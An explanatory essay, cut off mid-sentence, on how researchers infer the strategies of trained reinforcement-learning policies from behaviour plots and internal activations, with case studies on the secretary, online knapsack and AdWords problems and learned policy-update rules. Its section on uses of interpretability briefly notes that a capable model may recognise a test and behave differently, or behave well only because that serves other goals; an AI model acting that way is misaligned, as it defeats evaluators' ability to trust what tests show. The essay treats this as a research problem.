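# Inferring the strategies of trained policies from their behaviour, and how far the inferences can be trusted

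## Policies, strategies and four kinds of claim about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts learns to collect more reward. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, a beginner's guide, lists robot control, Go, Dota and Atari games among the field's successes. In modern work the part that learns is usually a neural network, so training produces a long list of numbers. The agent may perform very well, but nobody wrote down its strategy and nobody can read it off the list. Anyone who wants to know the strategy has to infer it from what the agent does or from what happens inside the network while the agent acts.

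### The basic vocabulary

A small invented case makes the terms concrete. A van can carry 100 kg. Parcels turn up one at a time, each with a weight and a delivery fee, and a network has to take or leave each parcel before the next one appears. (This is a toy form of the online knapsack problem, for which researchers have trained real policies.)

The state is the situation at one moment, which here means the weight and fee of the parcel on offer, the capacity still free, and the number of parcels yet to come. Strictly, a state is a complete description of the world and an observation is a partial one, but OpenAI warns that the usual notation blurs the two. An action is a move open to the agent, here "take" or "leave". The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, such as the fee for a parcel it takes and zero for one it leaves. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run.

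Many set-ups also reduce the value of later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a discount factor of 0.99 makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. A policy may therefore hurry only because of γ.

A policy is a mapping from the state an agent observes to the action it takes, or to probabilities over actions, written π(a | s). A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and stochastic if its action can vary, as when an agent takes a given parcel 90% of the time. Those probabilities are sometimes hard to obtain. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, study a language model that moves through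 a grid one square at a time. They estimate its policy by counting how often it makes each move over repeated runs, because the probabilities the model assigns to its output go to 1 once it has finished reasoning.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. Its probability is a product:

P(τ | π) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factors p and P belong to the environment (which parcel turns up next) and the factors π to the policy. If the policy gives some action a probability of zero, every trajectory through that action also has probability zero. Visited states are the states a policy reaches when it runs. A policy that always fills the van by noon never faces an empty van at four o'clock, so watching it run, however long, won't show what it would do with one. The agent's own actions affect which data it sees next, which Liu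 lists in *RL Basics* among the differences from ordinary supervised learning.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. With 50 kg free and 20 parcels to come, it might be 130 euros. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A network that has learned either function is a scoring function, meaning any learned function that assigns a number to a state, an action or an update.

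### How training sets the weights

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Policy gradients, a large family of training methods, make actions that led to higher return more probable and actions that led to lower return less probable, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains. Suppose the van's agent runs its current policy for a day. At one point, the value function estimates that the rest of the day will bring in 130 euros. The agent takes the parcel on offer, and the fees from then on total 150 euros, 20 more than the estimate. The algorithm therefore computes which way to change each weight to make "take" more probable in that state, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. It then does the same for the day's other decisions, and for thousands of further days.

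Q-learning takes a different route. The network learns Q(s, a), and the agent picks whichever action scores highest. After each action the algorithm corrects the score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, and α a small step size. Suppose "take" has a score of 130, the parcel pays 20 euros, and the best score in the next state is 120. With α at 0.1 and no discount, the new score is 130 + 0.1 × (20 + 120 − 130), or 131.

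Neither procedure includes a step that states a rule. For the van problem, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size in OpenAI's sample code, would have 4,610 adjustable numbers, and the rule "take parcels above two euros a kilogram" would not be written anywhere among them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

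### One graph, four claims

Suppose a researcher feeds the trained network a series of 10 kg parcels, always with 50 kg free and 20 parcels to come, and plots the probability of "take" against the fee per kilogram. The curve stays near 0 up to 2 euros per kilogram and near 1 above that. A graph of action probabilities against one or two inputs, with the other inputs held fixed, is called a decision-rule plot. The researcher might naturally say that the network's strategy is to load by value for weight. Because "strategy" has no fixed technical meaning, that statement could be any of four claims.

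A description claim reports what the policy did on the inputs the researcher tested. For example, with 10 kg parcels, 50 kg of capacity free and 20 parcels still to come, the policy took parcels above 2 euros per kilogram and left the rest. This claim adds only the test conditions to the curve, whose axes don't show them. Getting different frequencies from the same inputs in a repeat test would refute it.

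A rule claim covers all inputs of a stated kind. An example is the claim that the policy takes any parcel that fits and pays more than 2 euros per kilogram, whatever its weight, the free capacity or the time of day. Most of those cases are untested, and one repeatable exception would refute the claim, such as a 5 kg parcel at 3 euros per kilogram that the policy leaves behind when 8 kg remain free. A more serious problem is that every parcel in the invented graph weighed 10 kg, so "more than 2 euros per kilogram" and "more than 20 euros" pick out the same parcels. This is a case of underdetermination, in which several accounts fit the same evidence. A 30 kg parcel with a fee of 45 euros would distinguish the two rules, because it pays more than 20 euros but only 1.5 euros per kilogram.

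A goal claim is about what the policy aims at, such as the largest total of fees by the end of the day. It adds a prediction about how the rule will change when circumstances do. Suppose the last parcel of the day weighs 10 kg and pays 10 euros, with 50 kg still free. The space has no other use, so a policy that maximises total fees takes the parcel, even though 1 euro per kg is half the supposed threshold. If the rule claim is right, the policy refuses the parcel. Both claims seem plausible from the graph, but they cannot both be exactly true.

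If the policy leaves that last parcel every time, the result is evidence against the goal, but it may not be decisive, because a network that never learned to use the count of remaining parcels would leave it too. Arghal and colleagues make the general point that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks an ability, even if it has the goal. They also describe the reverse problem, where a system with other goals behaves well because good behaviour happens to serve those goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a degree of fit between a formal model and the system. Part of their case concerns how finely to specify a goal. For example, "the most fees" and "the most fees up to 400 euros a day" are equivalent on every day that brings in less than 400. Having so many possible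 goals seems to me enough to make any single goal label provisional, even if goals are real and measurable.

OpenAI notes that people often say "policy" where they mean "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." This usage can hide an inference from the reward used in training to the policy's goal. The training algorithm does push reward up, but the design of the training is not enough to establish whether the finished policy aims at reward.

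A mechanism claim is about how the network computes its choice. The network might divide the fee by the weight and compare the result with 2, or it might subtract twice the weight from the fee and check whether the result is positive. For any positive weight, fee ÷ weight > 2 exactly when fee − 2 × weight > 0, so the two mechanisms agree on every parcel, and no behavioural test of take-or-leave decisions can tell them apart. They differ only in the values computed inside the network. A 10 kg parcel at 30 euros and a 30 kg parcel at 90 euros both have a ratio of 3, but the subtraction gives 10 for the first and 30 for the second. If the internal quantity that drives the decision triples between these parcels, the network is not using the division mechanism.

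Cognitive science makes a similar division. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the three levels of the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations that solve it, and their physical realisation. Mechanism claims belong to the lower two levels. Goal claims resemble the top level, but they concern the trained policy, whereas the paper starts its top-level analysis from the training objective, which is known because people wrote it.

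### Observing behaviour and examining internals

Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through its inputs and outputs on a finite test set, treating the model as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines the computation inside the model through its weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network's units produce for a particular input. Behavioural work takes little time and few resources, and it doesn't need access to the weights. It can establish descriptions, and it can test rules and goals if the researcher makes interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to the environment, or to the activations inside the network, that tests a causal claim.

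A surrogate is a readable model, such as a decision tree or a short program, that a researcher fits to imitate a policy. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that use surrogates, half of them decision trees. A tree may match the policy on nearly every visited state but differ from it on out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training inputs), such as a parcel with a fee of 5,000 euros.

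The least invasive tool for studying the inside of a network is the probe, a small model trained to read some quantity, such as the fee per kilogram, from the activations. According to *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a probe has little capacity of its own, so if it succeeds, the information must already be in the activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations. In activation patching, they replace the activations of chosen components with values from a different input and record how the output changes. If a group of units is thought to carry the fee per kilogram, patching in values from a poorly paid parcel should make the policy leave a well-paid one. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to an average.

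*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong a claim each result supports. It uses the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this one case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The paper's running example is a language model that refuses some requests. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a certain layer. A successful replacement of activations shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism.

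Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produces the behaviour. It is separate from how convincing the explanation sounds and from how well a surrogate copies the policy's actions. A decision tree that divides fee by weight would copy a subtracting network's actions perfectly but misdescribe its computation. Barez and colleagues report a common standard for explanations that name particular components. Removing those components should destroy the behaviour, and keeping only them should preserve it. Even with good scores, a causal conclusion requires a further argument, which is often missing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found none with a section setting out the assumptions that argument would rest on.

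### What people want the inferences for

One reason to infer a strategy is to use it ourselves. A network trained on chess or Go may find solutions its developers did not anticipate, and Barez and colleagues describe interpretability as partly a way to learn from a model. A rule claim can be enough for this purpose, even if it is slightly wrong. A dispatcher who adopts the threshold of 2 euros per kilogram can test it on her own parcels, and if it earns money, it hardly matters whether the network followed it.

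Predicting failures requires more, because failures tend to come from inputs nobody tested. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, describes an agent that learned the platform game CoinRun with the coin always in the same position. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still played competently but went to the old position. An accurate description of its behaviour in training would not have predicted this.

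The most demanding use is to judge whether people can rely on a system where mistakes have serious consequences. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. These limits are good reasons to examine a model's internal mechanisms but weaker reasons to trust the findings, since explanations of those mechanisms are often incomplete. According to the same survey, the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is also largely untested.

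## Decision rules read from input-output plots

A decision-rule plot is easiest to judge when mathematicians have already worked out the best rule, because readers can compare the network's curve with that rule. In *A New Dog Learns Old Tricks*, Kong, Liaw and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on each of three such problems and plotted its outputs against its inputs. The problems were the secretary problem, the online knapsack problem and AdWords, which is about sharing out advertising slots among advertisers with limited budgets.

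In all three problems, items arrive one at a time and every decision is final, as with the parcels offered to the van. Each problem has a classic algorithm that fits in a few lines. The aim was to see whether REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, would lead a network to learn that algorithm in a form that works on inputs of any length. The networks therefore mostly received fractions, such as the share of the queue that has gone by, instead of counts.

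Kong and colleagues ask whether good scores on inputs of many lengths would justify saying that a network has learned the correct algorithm, and they propose to find out by plotting. They write in the abstract that the learned behaviours are "consistent with the optimal algorithms", but in the list of results that "the models discover the classic algorithms". The weaker wording needs only description claims, while the stronger one is at least a rule claim. Because an algorithm is a procedure, many readers will also take the stronger wording as a mechanism claim.

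### The secretary problem

An employer interviews n applicants in random order and succeeds only by hiring the best of them. After each interview, the employer can rank everyone seen so far but must accept or reject the applicant on the spot. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) gives the classic solution, in which the employer rejects the first r applicants and then accepts the first one who is better than all of those r.

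The chance of success follows from a short argument. The best applicant is equally likely to be in any position j. If j comes after the first r, the employer gets as far as that applicant only if nobody in between was tempting, which means that the best of the earlier j − 1 applicants must be among the r rejected ones. The probability of that is r/(j − 1). Adding up over all positions gives

P = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

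For large n, with x = r/n as the fraction rejected, this becomes

P ≈ −x ln x

The maximum is at x = 1/e, or about 0.368, where the chance of success is also 1/e. That value of x is the limit as the number of applicants, n, grows. With 11 applicants, for example, the best rule rejects the first four, or 36%. *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e* (2026) characterises the exact number to reject for every n by comparing the success probabilities of neighbouring cut-offs.

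In Kong and colleagues' simplest version, the network's two inputs for each item were the fraction of the queue that had gone by and a 1 or 0 for whether the item was the best so far. The network had three hidden layers of 50 units and received a reward of +1 for picking the best item and −1 otherwise. Training began with queues of 10 items and worked up to 100. At 100 items, the network picked the best item with probability 0.371, compared with 0.373 for the classic algorithm in the same kind of simulation.

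That near-tie is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the curve −x ln x is very flat around its peak. A policy that rejects the first 30% succeeds with probability 0.361, and one that rejects the first 45% with probability 0.359. Every cut-off between 0.27 and 0.47 comes within 0.015 of the maximum, and the paper gives 0.015 as the standard deviation of the network's score. The plot distinguishes these policies because it shows where the network switches from rejecting to accepting. The switch comes at around 1/e, close to the optimal rule.

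For this version, a plot can cover every possible input. A queue of 100 items allows at most 200 different inputs (100 positions, each with a 1 or a 0), so two curves would show every decision the policy can make at that length. A claim about the policy's rule for queues of 100 would then need no extrapolation.

The paper's test on a longer queue adds less evidence. With 2,000 items, both the network and the classic algorithm scored 0.372, although training had stopped at 100 items. But the network receives its position only as a fraction of the queue, so a cut-off at 0.37 moves from item 37 to item 740 without further learning. The choice of inputs therefore explains most of the network's success on the longer queue. It also spared the network part of the classic procedure, in which the employer has to remember the best applicant so far. Here the environment made that comparison and gave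 the network the result.

Three further versions changed what the network could see. In the percentile version it saw each item's rank among the items so far. In another it saw the item's actual value, which always came from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Waiting makes little sense there, because a value of 0.99 is worth taking even if it comes first. The best rule is a threshold that falls as the queue runs out, and it succeeds about 58% of the time. In the last version each run had its own distribution, uniform between two random numbers, and the network saw the item's value and the highest value before it. These are the success rates at 100 items:

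| What the network saw, besides the fraction of the queue | Reference algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the item is the best so far | 0.373 | 0.371 |
| The item's rank among those so far | 0.370 | 0.358 |
| The item's value, same distribution every run | about 0.58 | 0.530 |
| The item's value and the highest earlier value, new distribution every run | 0.370 | 0.267 |

The third row supports the use of plots. Kong and colleagues report that the curves for this version had the falling threshold that theory predicts. Networks of the same design therefore produced a step in one problem and a falling threshold in another, so the shape is unlikely to be an artefact of the architecture or the plotting method.

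A plot can match a known rule even when the policy does not always follow that rule, as the last row shows. The plot for this version has a threshold at about 1/e, an agreement that Kong and colleagues call somewhat surprising. Yet a policy that waits for 37% of the queue and then takes the first new maximum succeeds about 37% of the time, and the network succeeded only 26.7% of the time. A rule of the same form would score that low only with a cut-off near 0.13 or 0.67, so the network must depart from the classic rule in situations the plot does not show.

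This network's errors probably arise when it compares the new value with the old maximum, a comparison it had to make for itself. The range of values averages a third of a unit, so the two highest values are typically about 0.03 apart in a queue of 10 and about 0.003 apart in a queue of 100. A network that has trouble distinguishing close values would do well on short queues and badly on long ones. The scores fit this pattern, falling from 0.404 at 10 items to 0.366 at 20, 0.331 at 50 and 0.267 at 100. This explanation is a guess, but plotting the acceptance probability against the gap between the new value and the old maximum would test it.

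### The knapsack threshold

The online knapsack problem is the van's problem in general form, with a value and a size for each item and a total capacity B. The classic algorithm, Bang-per-Buck, does more than compare each item's value-to-size ratio with a threshold, because it first has to find the threshold:

1. It accepts a small initial share p of the items, whatever their ratios, and treats them as a sample.
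2. It finds the lowest ratio at which the sample items at or above that ratio would still fit into the sample's share of the capacity.
3. From then on it accepts every item that fits and has a higher ratio.

(Kong and colleagues write the whole capacity B in the second step, but they probably mean p × B, since a small sample would nearly always fit into B.) If the van's parcels are poorly paid one day, the sample reflects this and the threshold is lower.

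The network's inputs were the item's value, its size, the fraction of the queue gone by and the fraction of the capacity used. Kong and colleagues drew values and sizes independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and tried three settings: 200 items with a capacity of 20, 500 with 50, and 1,000 with 50. They plotted the probability of acceptance against the value-to-size ratio. The curves rise at similar ratios in the first two settings, where about a fifth of the items fit, and at a higher ratio in the third, where only a tenth fit. Kong and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned Bang-per-Buck with the correct threshold for each distribution.

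Only the second half of that conclusion is well supported. The four inputs contain no information about the ratios of earlier items, except for the slight indication given by how full the knapsack is, which depends on past choices. A network with these inputs can hardly carry out steps 1 and 2. It can still do well because the distribution never changed within a setting, so training could build a suitable threshold into the weights.

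The right constant threshold can be computed for this distribution. With a threshold t of at least 1, the expected size taken per arriving item is 1/(6t²) and the expected value is 1/(3t). To use 20 units of capacity over 200 items, t must be about 1.29, which gives an expected total value of 51.6. For 50 units over 1,000 items, t is about 1.83 and the total is 183. In practice, a fixed threshold would collect a few per cent less, because the knapsack sometimes fills early and sometimes stays partly empty. In the paper's simulations, Bang-per-Buck collected 51.2 and 182.2 in these two settings. The network collected 49.5 and 174.9, about 96% as much, and a constant threshold would be enough to explain those scores.

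Kong and colleagues devised an experiment that separates the two readings. Every item has value 1. In half of the runs, type X, the items have size 1 or 4 with equal probability. In the other half, type Y, they have size 4 or 16. The policy should leave an item of size 4 in X, where it is the larger size, and take it in Y, where it is the smaller. No constant threshold can do both, but an algorithm that uses information from earlier items can, because a single item of size 1 or 16 identifies the type.

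With the original four inputs, the network reached 73% of the optimal value. It took items of size 4 in both types of run, which is equivalent to using one threshold between 1/16 and 1/4. If there are enough small items to fill the knapsack, this rule is optimal in Y, but in X it uses 2.5 units of capacity per item where 1 would do, so it collects 40% of the best total. The average across X and Y would then be 70%, close to the observed 73%.

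When Kong and colleagues added a histogram of the ratios seen so far to the inputs, the network reached 95% of optimal. It took only items of size 1 in X and only items of size 4 in Y. So the first network had learned a constant suited to its training distribution, and this experiment is the best evidence for that. It is still unclear whether the second network had learned Bang-per-Buck. It would behave this way if it could read a threshold off any histogram, but also if it simply rejected items of size 4 once the histogram showed an item of size 1. Testing it on a third type of run, such as one with sizes 2 and 8, would begin to distinguish these possibilities. Kong and colleagues leave finding a learner that works for every distribution to future work.

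They also leave open whether a network could keep such a record itself, instead of receiving it from the environment. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) suggests that this is feasible. Its transformers can write to a few internal vectors and carry them from step to step. One of their tasks is to learn which of several advisers to trust. The classic algorithm for this task, Weighted Majority, keeps a running weight for each adviser. The transformers performed about as well as Weighted Majority, although training never specified what the vectors should contain. Similar performance does not show that they use the same rule, however, since many different rules can achieve the same score, as the secretary problem shows.

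### AdWords and the trade-off function

In AdWords, each advertiser has a budget. Advertising slots arrive one at a time with the advertisers' bids, and the policy gives each slot to one advertiser or to nobody. The aim is to collect as much money as possible. One simple strategy, Greedy, always sells to the highest bidder, but it may exhaust the budget of an advertiser who turns out to be the only one interested in later slots. Another, Balance, sells to the interested advertiser who has spent the smallest fraction of their budget, but it may pass over a much higher bid.

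The classic algorithm, MSVV (named after Mehta, Saberi, Vazirani and Vazirani), combines the two. It multiplies each bid by a factor ψ that shrinks as the advertiser's budget runs down, and sells to the advertiser with the highest product. If every bid is small compared with the budgets, MSVV earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what a seller with perfect foresight could earn, and no online algorithm can guarantee more.

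Kong and colleagues print the factor as ψ(x) = e^(1−x). The usual form, given by Mehta (2011) in *Online Matching and Adwords*, is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the unspent fraction of the budget, or 1 − e^(s−1) in terms of the spent fraction s. The difference is presumably a misprint, since Mehta co-wrote the 2019 paper and helped devise the original algorithm. It matters only when bids are unequal, because both forms fall as spending rises and so reduce to Balance when all bids are equal. Suppose the rivals all bid 1 and have spent half their budgets. To win the slot, an advertiser who has spent nothing must bid 0.62 under the usual form and 0.61 under the printed one. An advertiser who has spent 90% must bid 4.13 under the usual form and 1.49 under the printed one.

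The first AdWords network had five hidden layers of 500 units. In its first task every bid was either 0 or 1, so the classic solution was Balance. Kong and colleagues trained the network on two families of inputs known to be difficult. In the first, the adversarial graph, advertisers drop out one after another, and no online algorithm can earn more than 63% of the maximum on average when their order is shuffled. Greedy does quite well on that family, so they added the thick-z graph, on which Greedy earns only about half of the maximum.

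The resulting plot has one curve for each advertiser, showing the probability that it receives the slot as its spending goes from 0 to 100% of its budget, while all the other advertisers stay at 50% and everyone bids 1. A second plot shows the average of these curves. The probability falls as spending rises. Kong and colleagues describe the result as "some version of balancing" but say the network had not learned the exact trade-offs.

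### What slicing and averaging can hide

With ten advertisers the network has 20 inputs, ten bids and ten spending levels. Each curve varies one of them and holds the other 19 fixed. The particular values matter a great deal here. Consider three rules for when an advertiser should get a slot that everyone wants:

- its spending is lower than that of every rival (Balance);
- its spending is lower than the rivals' average;
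- its spending is below 50%, whatever the rivals have spent.

If all the rivals are at 50%, the lowest rival, the average rival and the constant are all at 50%, so the three rules produce the same curve. The rules differ if one rival is at 20%, the other eight are at 60% and the advertiser is at 40%. Balance then gives the slot to the rival at 20%, while the advertiser still qualifies under the other two rules. Because Balance compares the advertisers' spending levels, the informative inputs are those where the rivals differ from one another, and the published slice has none. The slice therefore cannot show what statisticians call an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

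Averaging the curves can also hide differences between advertisers. Suppose a network gives five of the advertisers the slot whenever their spending is below 70%, and the other five only when it is below 30%. The average curve is then 1 up to 30%, one half from there to 70%, and 0 beyond. It looks like soft, cautious balancing, although the network applies a sharp cutoff to every advertiser and favours five of them. Kong and colleagues print the separate curves beside the average, so readers can check for this, which they could not do from the average alone.

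The plot for unequal bids has both features. Again the other advertisers are at 50% and bid 1, and each curve shows the lowest bid with which the remaining advertiser gets the slot at least half the time. A dotted line marks the corresponding bid under MSVV. Every bid in training was below 1, but under MSVV an advertiser who has spent more than 50% needs a bid above 1 to beat these rivals, as the example of 4.13 shows. Over that half of the axis, comparing the network with MSVV therefore requires bids outside the training range. Within that range, the plot supports the modest conclusion that an advertiser who has spent more needs a higher bid.

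Kong and colleagues acknowledge most of these shortcomings. Besides the missed trade-offs, they report that a second network, which received spending levels sorted into a few bins, failed to balance properly when nearly all the advertisers were in the same bin. They suspect that it could not distinguish a small fraction from zero. They also call for harder training inputs that would force a network to recover MSVV more accurately. The scores on the first task agree with the plots, since the network earned between 80% and nearly 100% of what Balance earned, depending on the input family and the budgets. With unequal bids, however, the network did not need to follow MSVV's rule to match its revenue, just as equal performance did not require the same rule in the secretary problem. On sequences of 1,000 slots, the network earned 474 and MSVV earned 471, a difference well within the noise.

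Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020) found a more basic weakness in the training. In *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, which shares Mehta and Sivakumar as authors with the 2019 paper, they write that training on the hardest distribution of inputs has a "fatal flaw". In their rock-paper-scissors example, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, but it does terribly against anyone who notices. Similarly, a policy can do as well as possible on the hardest AdWords inputs without being the algorithm that is safe on all inputs. In their own results for the small version of the adversarial graph, with 25 slots, Greedy earned almost as much on average as MSVV (17.12 against 17.16).

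The 2019 paper added the thick-z graph to try to close this gap. Zuzic and colleagues recreated that approach in outline and tested the resulting network on other inputs. It did well on the two families it had trained on, but it did worse on almost random inputs than on hard ones, although almost random inputs are so easy that even Greedy does very well on them. This is evidence against the claim that the network balances like the classic algorithm on all inputs, at least for networks trained this way. It doesn't settle what the original networks would have done, because the recreation used a different architecture.

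In their own method, a second network searches for inputs on which the first performs badly, and the first then trains on those. Their plots also improve on the earlier ones. They set up two advertisers, fixed one at a bid of 0.8 with half its budget left, and varied the other's bid and remaining budget over a 100 by 100 grid. Lines of equal probability on this grid show how much higher a bid must be to make up for a given amount of spent budget. Greedy would produce vertical lines, because it ignores budgets, while MSVV produces a family of curves. The network's lines closely resemble those of MSVV. The architecture also rules out favouritism, since it applies the same scoring network to every advertiser.

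The network's resemblance to MSVV has limits, though. On inputs modelled on real advertising markets, with five advertisers, MSVV earned 93.9% of the maximum, while the network trained only against its adversary earned 87.8%. A plot with one rival in one fixed position does not show that difference.

### What a known optimum contributes

These problems are close to ideal for decision-rule plots. The secretary and knapsack networks have two to four inputs, so a few graphs show much of what they can do. Theory also gives an exact prediction in advance, which the network's behaviour could contradict. The secretary cut-off could have been at 0.30 or 0.45 with hardly any loss of reward, yet it was close to 0.37. The knapsack threshold rose when capacity became scarcer. The balancing curves did not match the prediction, and Kong and colleagues could see the mismatch. In AdWords, tests on longer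 inputs add some support. The network with binned inputs, trained on sequences of 400 slots, earned 92% of what Balance earned at that length and 84% on a million slots. A policy that had memorised features of its training sequences would probably have done far worse on the longer input.

When the optimum is known, researchers also know what to plot. The value-to-size ratio is not among the knapsack network's inputs, but Kong and colleagues plotted it because Bang-per-Buck uses it. For a problem without a classic solution, nobody would know in advance that the ratio was worth plotting. The plot also has a limitation. An item of value 0.15 and size 0.1 has the same ratio as one of value 0.9 and size 0.6, so the two share a point on the graph even if the network treats them differently. Plotting value against size would reveal this. If the network really uses the ratio, the boundary between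 accepted and rejected items on that plot is a straight line through the origin.

In many inventory problems, the best policy is to order enough to bring the stock up to a fixed level. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) trained a network without building in that form, then plotted the order-up-to level implied by its decisions against the optimal level for 1,000 random products. Each product is a separate problem with its own demand, so agreement across all of them is less likely to be accidental than agreement along one slice. The comparison also showed that the network fell furthest short of the optimal policy for products with steady demand, and that the shortfall shrank as demand became more variable relative to its average.

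Agreement on the level is not enough to show that the network follows an order-up-to rule. Under such a rule, each extra unit in stock reduces the order by exactly one unit. Two networks could imply the same level at a typical stock, but only one might still order up to it when stock is very low or very high. Varying one product's stock while holding its demand fixed would distinguish them.

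## Learned scoring functions and what their plots show

Decision-rule plots show what a policy does. Many systems also contain learned numbers behind the choices, such as an estimate of what a parcel is worth, and researchers can plot those too. These plots may reveal something that never shows up in behaviour. How much researchers can learn about the policy from them depends on what the number was for.

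### What the score is for

In the simplest case, such as Q-learning, the agent takes whichever action has the highest score, Q(s, a). A plot with one curve per action then contains the whole decision rule, because the agent always takes the action whose curve is on top. Only the differences between the curves affect the choice, so adding 50 to the score of every action in a state would raise the predicted returns without changing the decision.

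In other systems the score only guided training, as the van's value function did. The developers could delete that function after training and the van would still load the same parcels. A plot of the function shows the return predicted during training, but the policy may not act in line with that prediction. In some chess networks, the value output even conflicts with the move the network chooses.

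The score can also be a learned reward, which training increases, or a learned loss, which training reduces. The score then shapes the policy during training, but the finished policy also depends on the environment and on how long training lasts. Several different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour. For both reasons, an interpretation of the score may not apply to the policy.

### A learned rule for updating policies

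In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) plotted a learned loss for policy-gradient training and derived a short formula from the plot.

Policy-gradient methods usually collect a batch of decisions and adjust the network several times on the same batch. The adjustments use two numbers for each decision. The advantage A is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. For the van's parcel it was about 20 euros, but Lu and colleagues rescale the advantages in each batch, so a value of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. The ratio r (no longer a reward) is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch. If "take" has gone from 50% to 60%, r is 1.2.

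A method that only maximised r × A would keep raising the probability of any action with a positive advantage, using data from an increasingly outdated policy. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a very widely used method, therefore gives no further benefit for raising r above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or for lowering r below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. The value of ε is fixed in advance, often at 0.2.

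PPO belongs to a family called Mirror Learning. For each sampled action, its members maximise

r × A − f(r, A)

where f is the drift function, a penalty on changing the policy. If f is never negative, and if both f and its slope are zero at r = 1, then a theorem guarantees that every update improves the policy and that the process converges to an optimal one. (The theorem assumes that each maximisation is exact, whereas real training takes a few approximate steps.) PPO is the special case in which f cancels r × A beyond the limits.

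Lu and colleagues used a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to learn f. They built it to satisfy the theorem's conditions and added PPO's penalty inside it, so that it started close to PPO. They trained it with evolution strategies, a method that makes random variations of the network's weights, trains a complete agent with each, and moves the weights towards the variations whose agents ended with the highest returns. They ran 672 rounds on a single task, Ant, in which a simulated robot learns to walk. They call the result Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO).

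### Reading the heat map

The learned function depends only on r and A, so a single heat map can show all of it within the plotted range. Lu and colleagues drew one with r on one axis, A on the other, and colour showing the derivative of r × A − f(r, A) with respect to r. Training makes the action more probable where this derivative is positive and less probable where it is negative. The derivative is a better choice than f itself because gradient training depends only on slopes.

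On PPO's map, the derivative equals A inside the limits and drops to zero beyond them. LPO's map differs in two places.

The first is the corner where an action had a negative advantage and has already become less probable. In this corner, PPO's derivative is zero below 1 − ε, but LPO's is positive in a large region, so training raises the action's probability again. Lu and colleagues call this rollback, a term from an earlier hand-designed variant of PPO. They interpret it as stopping the agent from giving up on actions that look poor for the moment.

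The other difference is that LPO keeps encouraging good actions that have already become more probable, after PPO has stopped. Its encouragement gets weaker and weaker, and it gives little to actions with the most extreme advantages. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism, and suggest that it helps because extreme advantages may come from errors in the value function.

Lu and colleagues then used the plot to predict that policies trained with LPO would have higher entropy (a measure of how random the choices are) than policies trained with PPO, because both features should keep probability spread over more actions. The LPO policies did have higher entropy on Ant across 10 random seeds. This is good evidence for their interpretation, because the plot does not show entropy and the result could have gone the other way. But they also write that LPO "has implicitly discovered entropy maximisation",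 which sounds like a claim that maximising entropy is a goal. The evolutionary search selected only for final return, and higher entropy may be a by-product.

### From the picture to a formula

Lu and colleagues next wrote down a function with the same two features and called the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation, or DPO. (It has no connection with Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models that shares the abbreviation.) With α = 2 and β = 0.6, the drift function is

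f = ReLU((r − 1)A − α tanh((r − 1)A/α)) if A ≥ 0

f = ReLU(log(r)A − β tanh(log(r)A/β)) if A < 0

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 or −1. The two terms nearly cancel for small changes, so there is almost no penalty, but the penalty grows for larger changes because tanh levels off.

Take an action with an advantage of −1 whose probability has halved, so that r = 0.5. Then log(r)A is 0.693, and the penalty is 0.693 − 0.6 × tanh(1.155), or about 0.20. The heat map shows the slope, which in this region is

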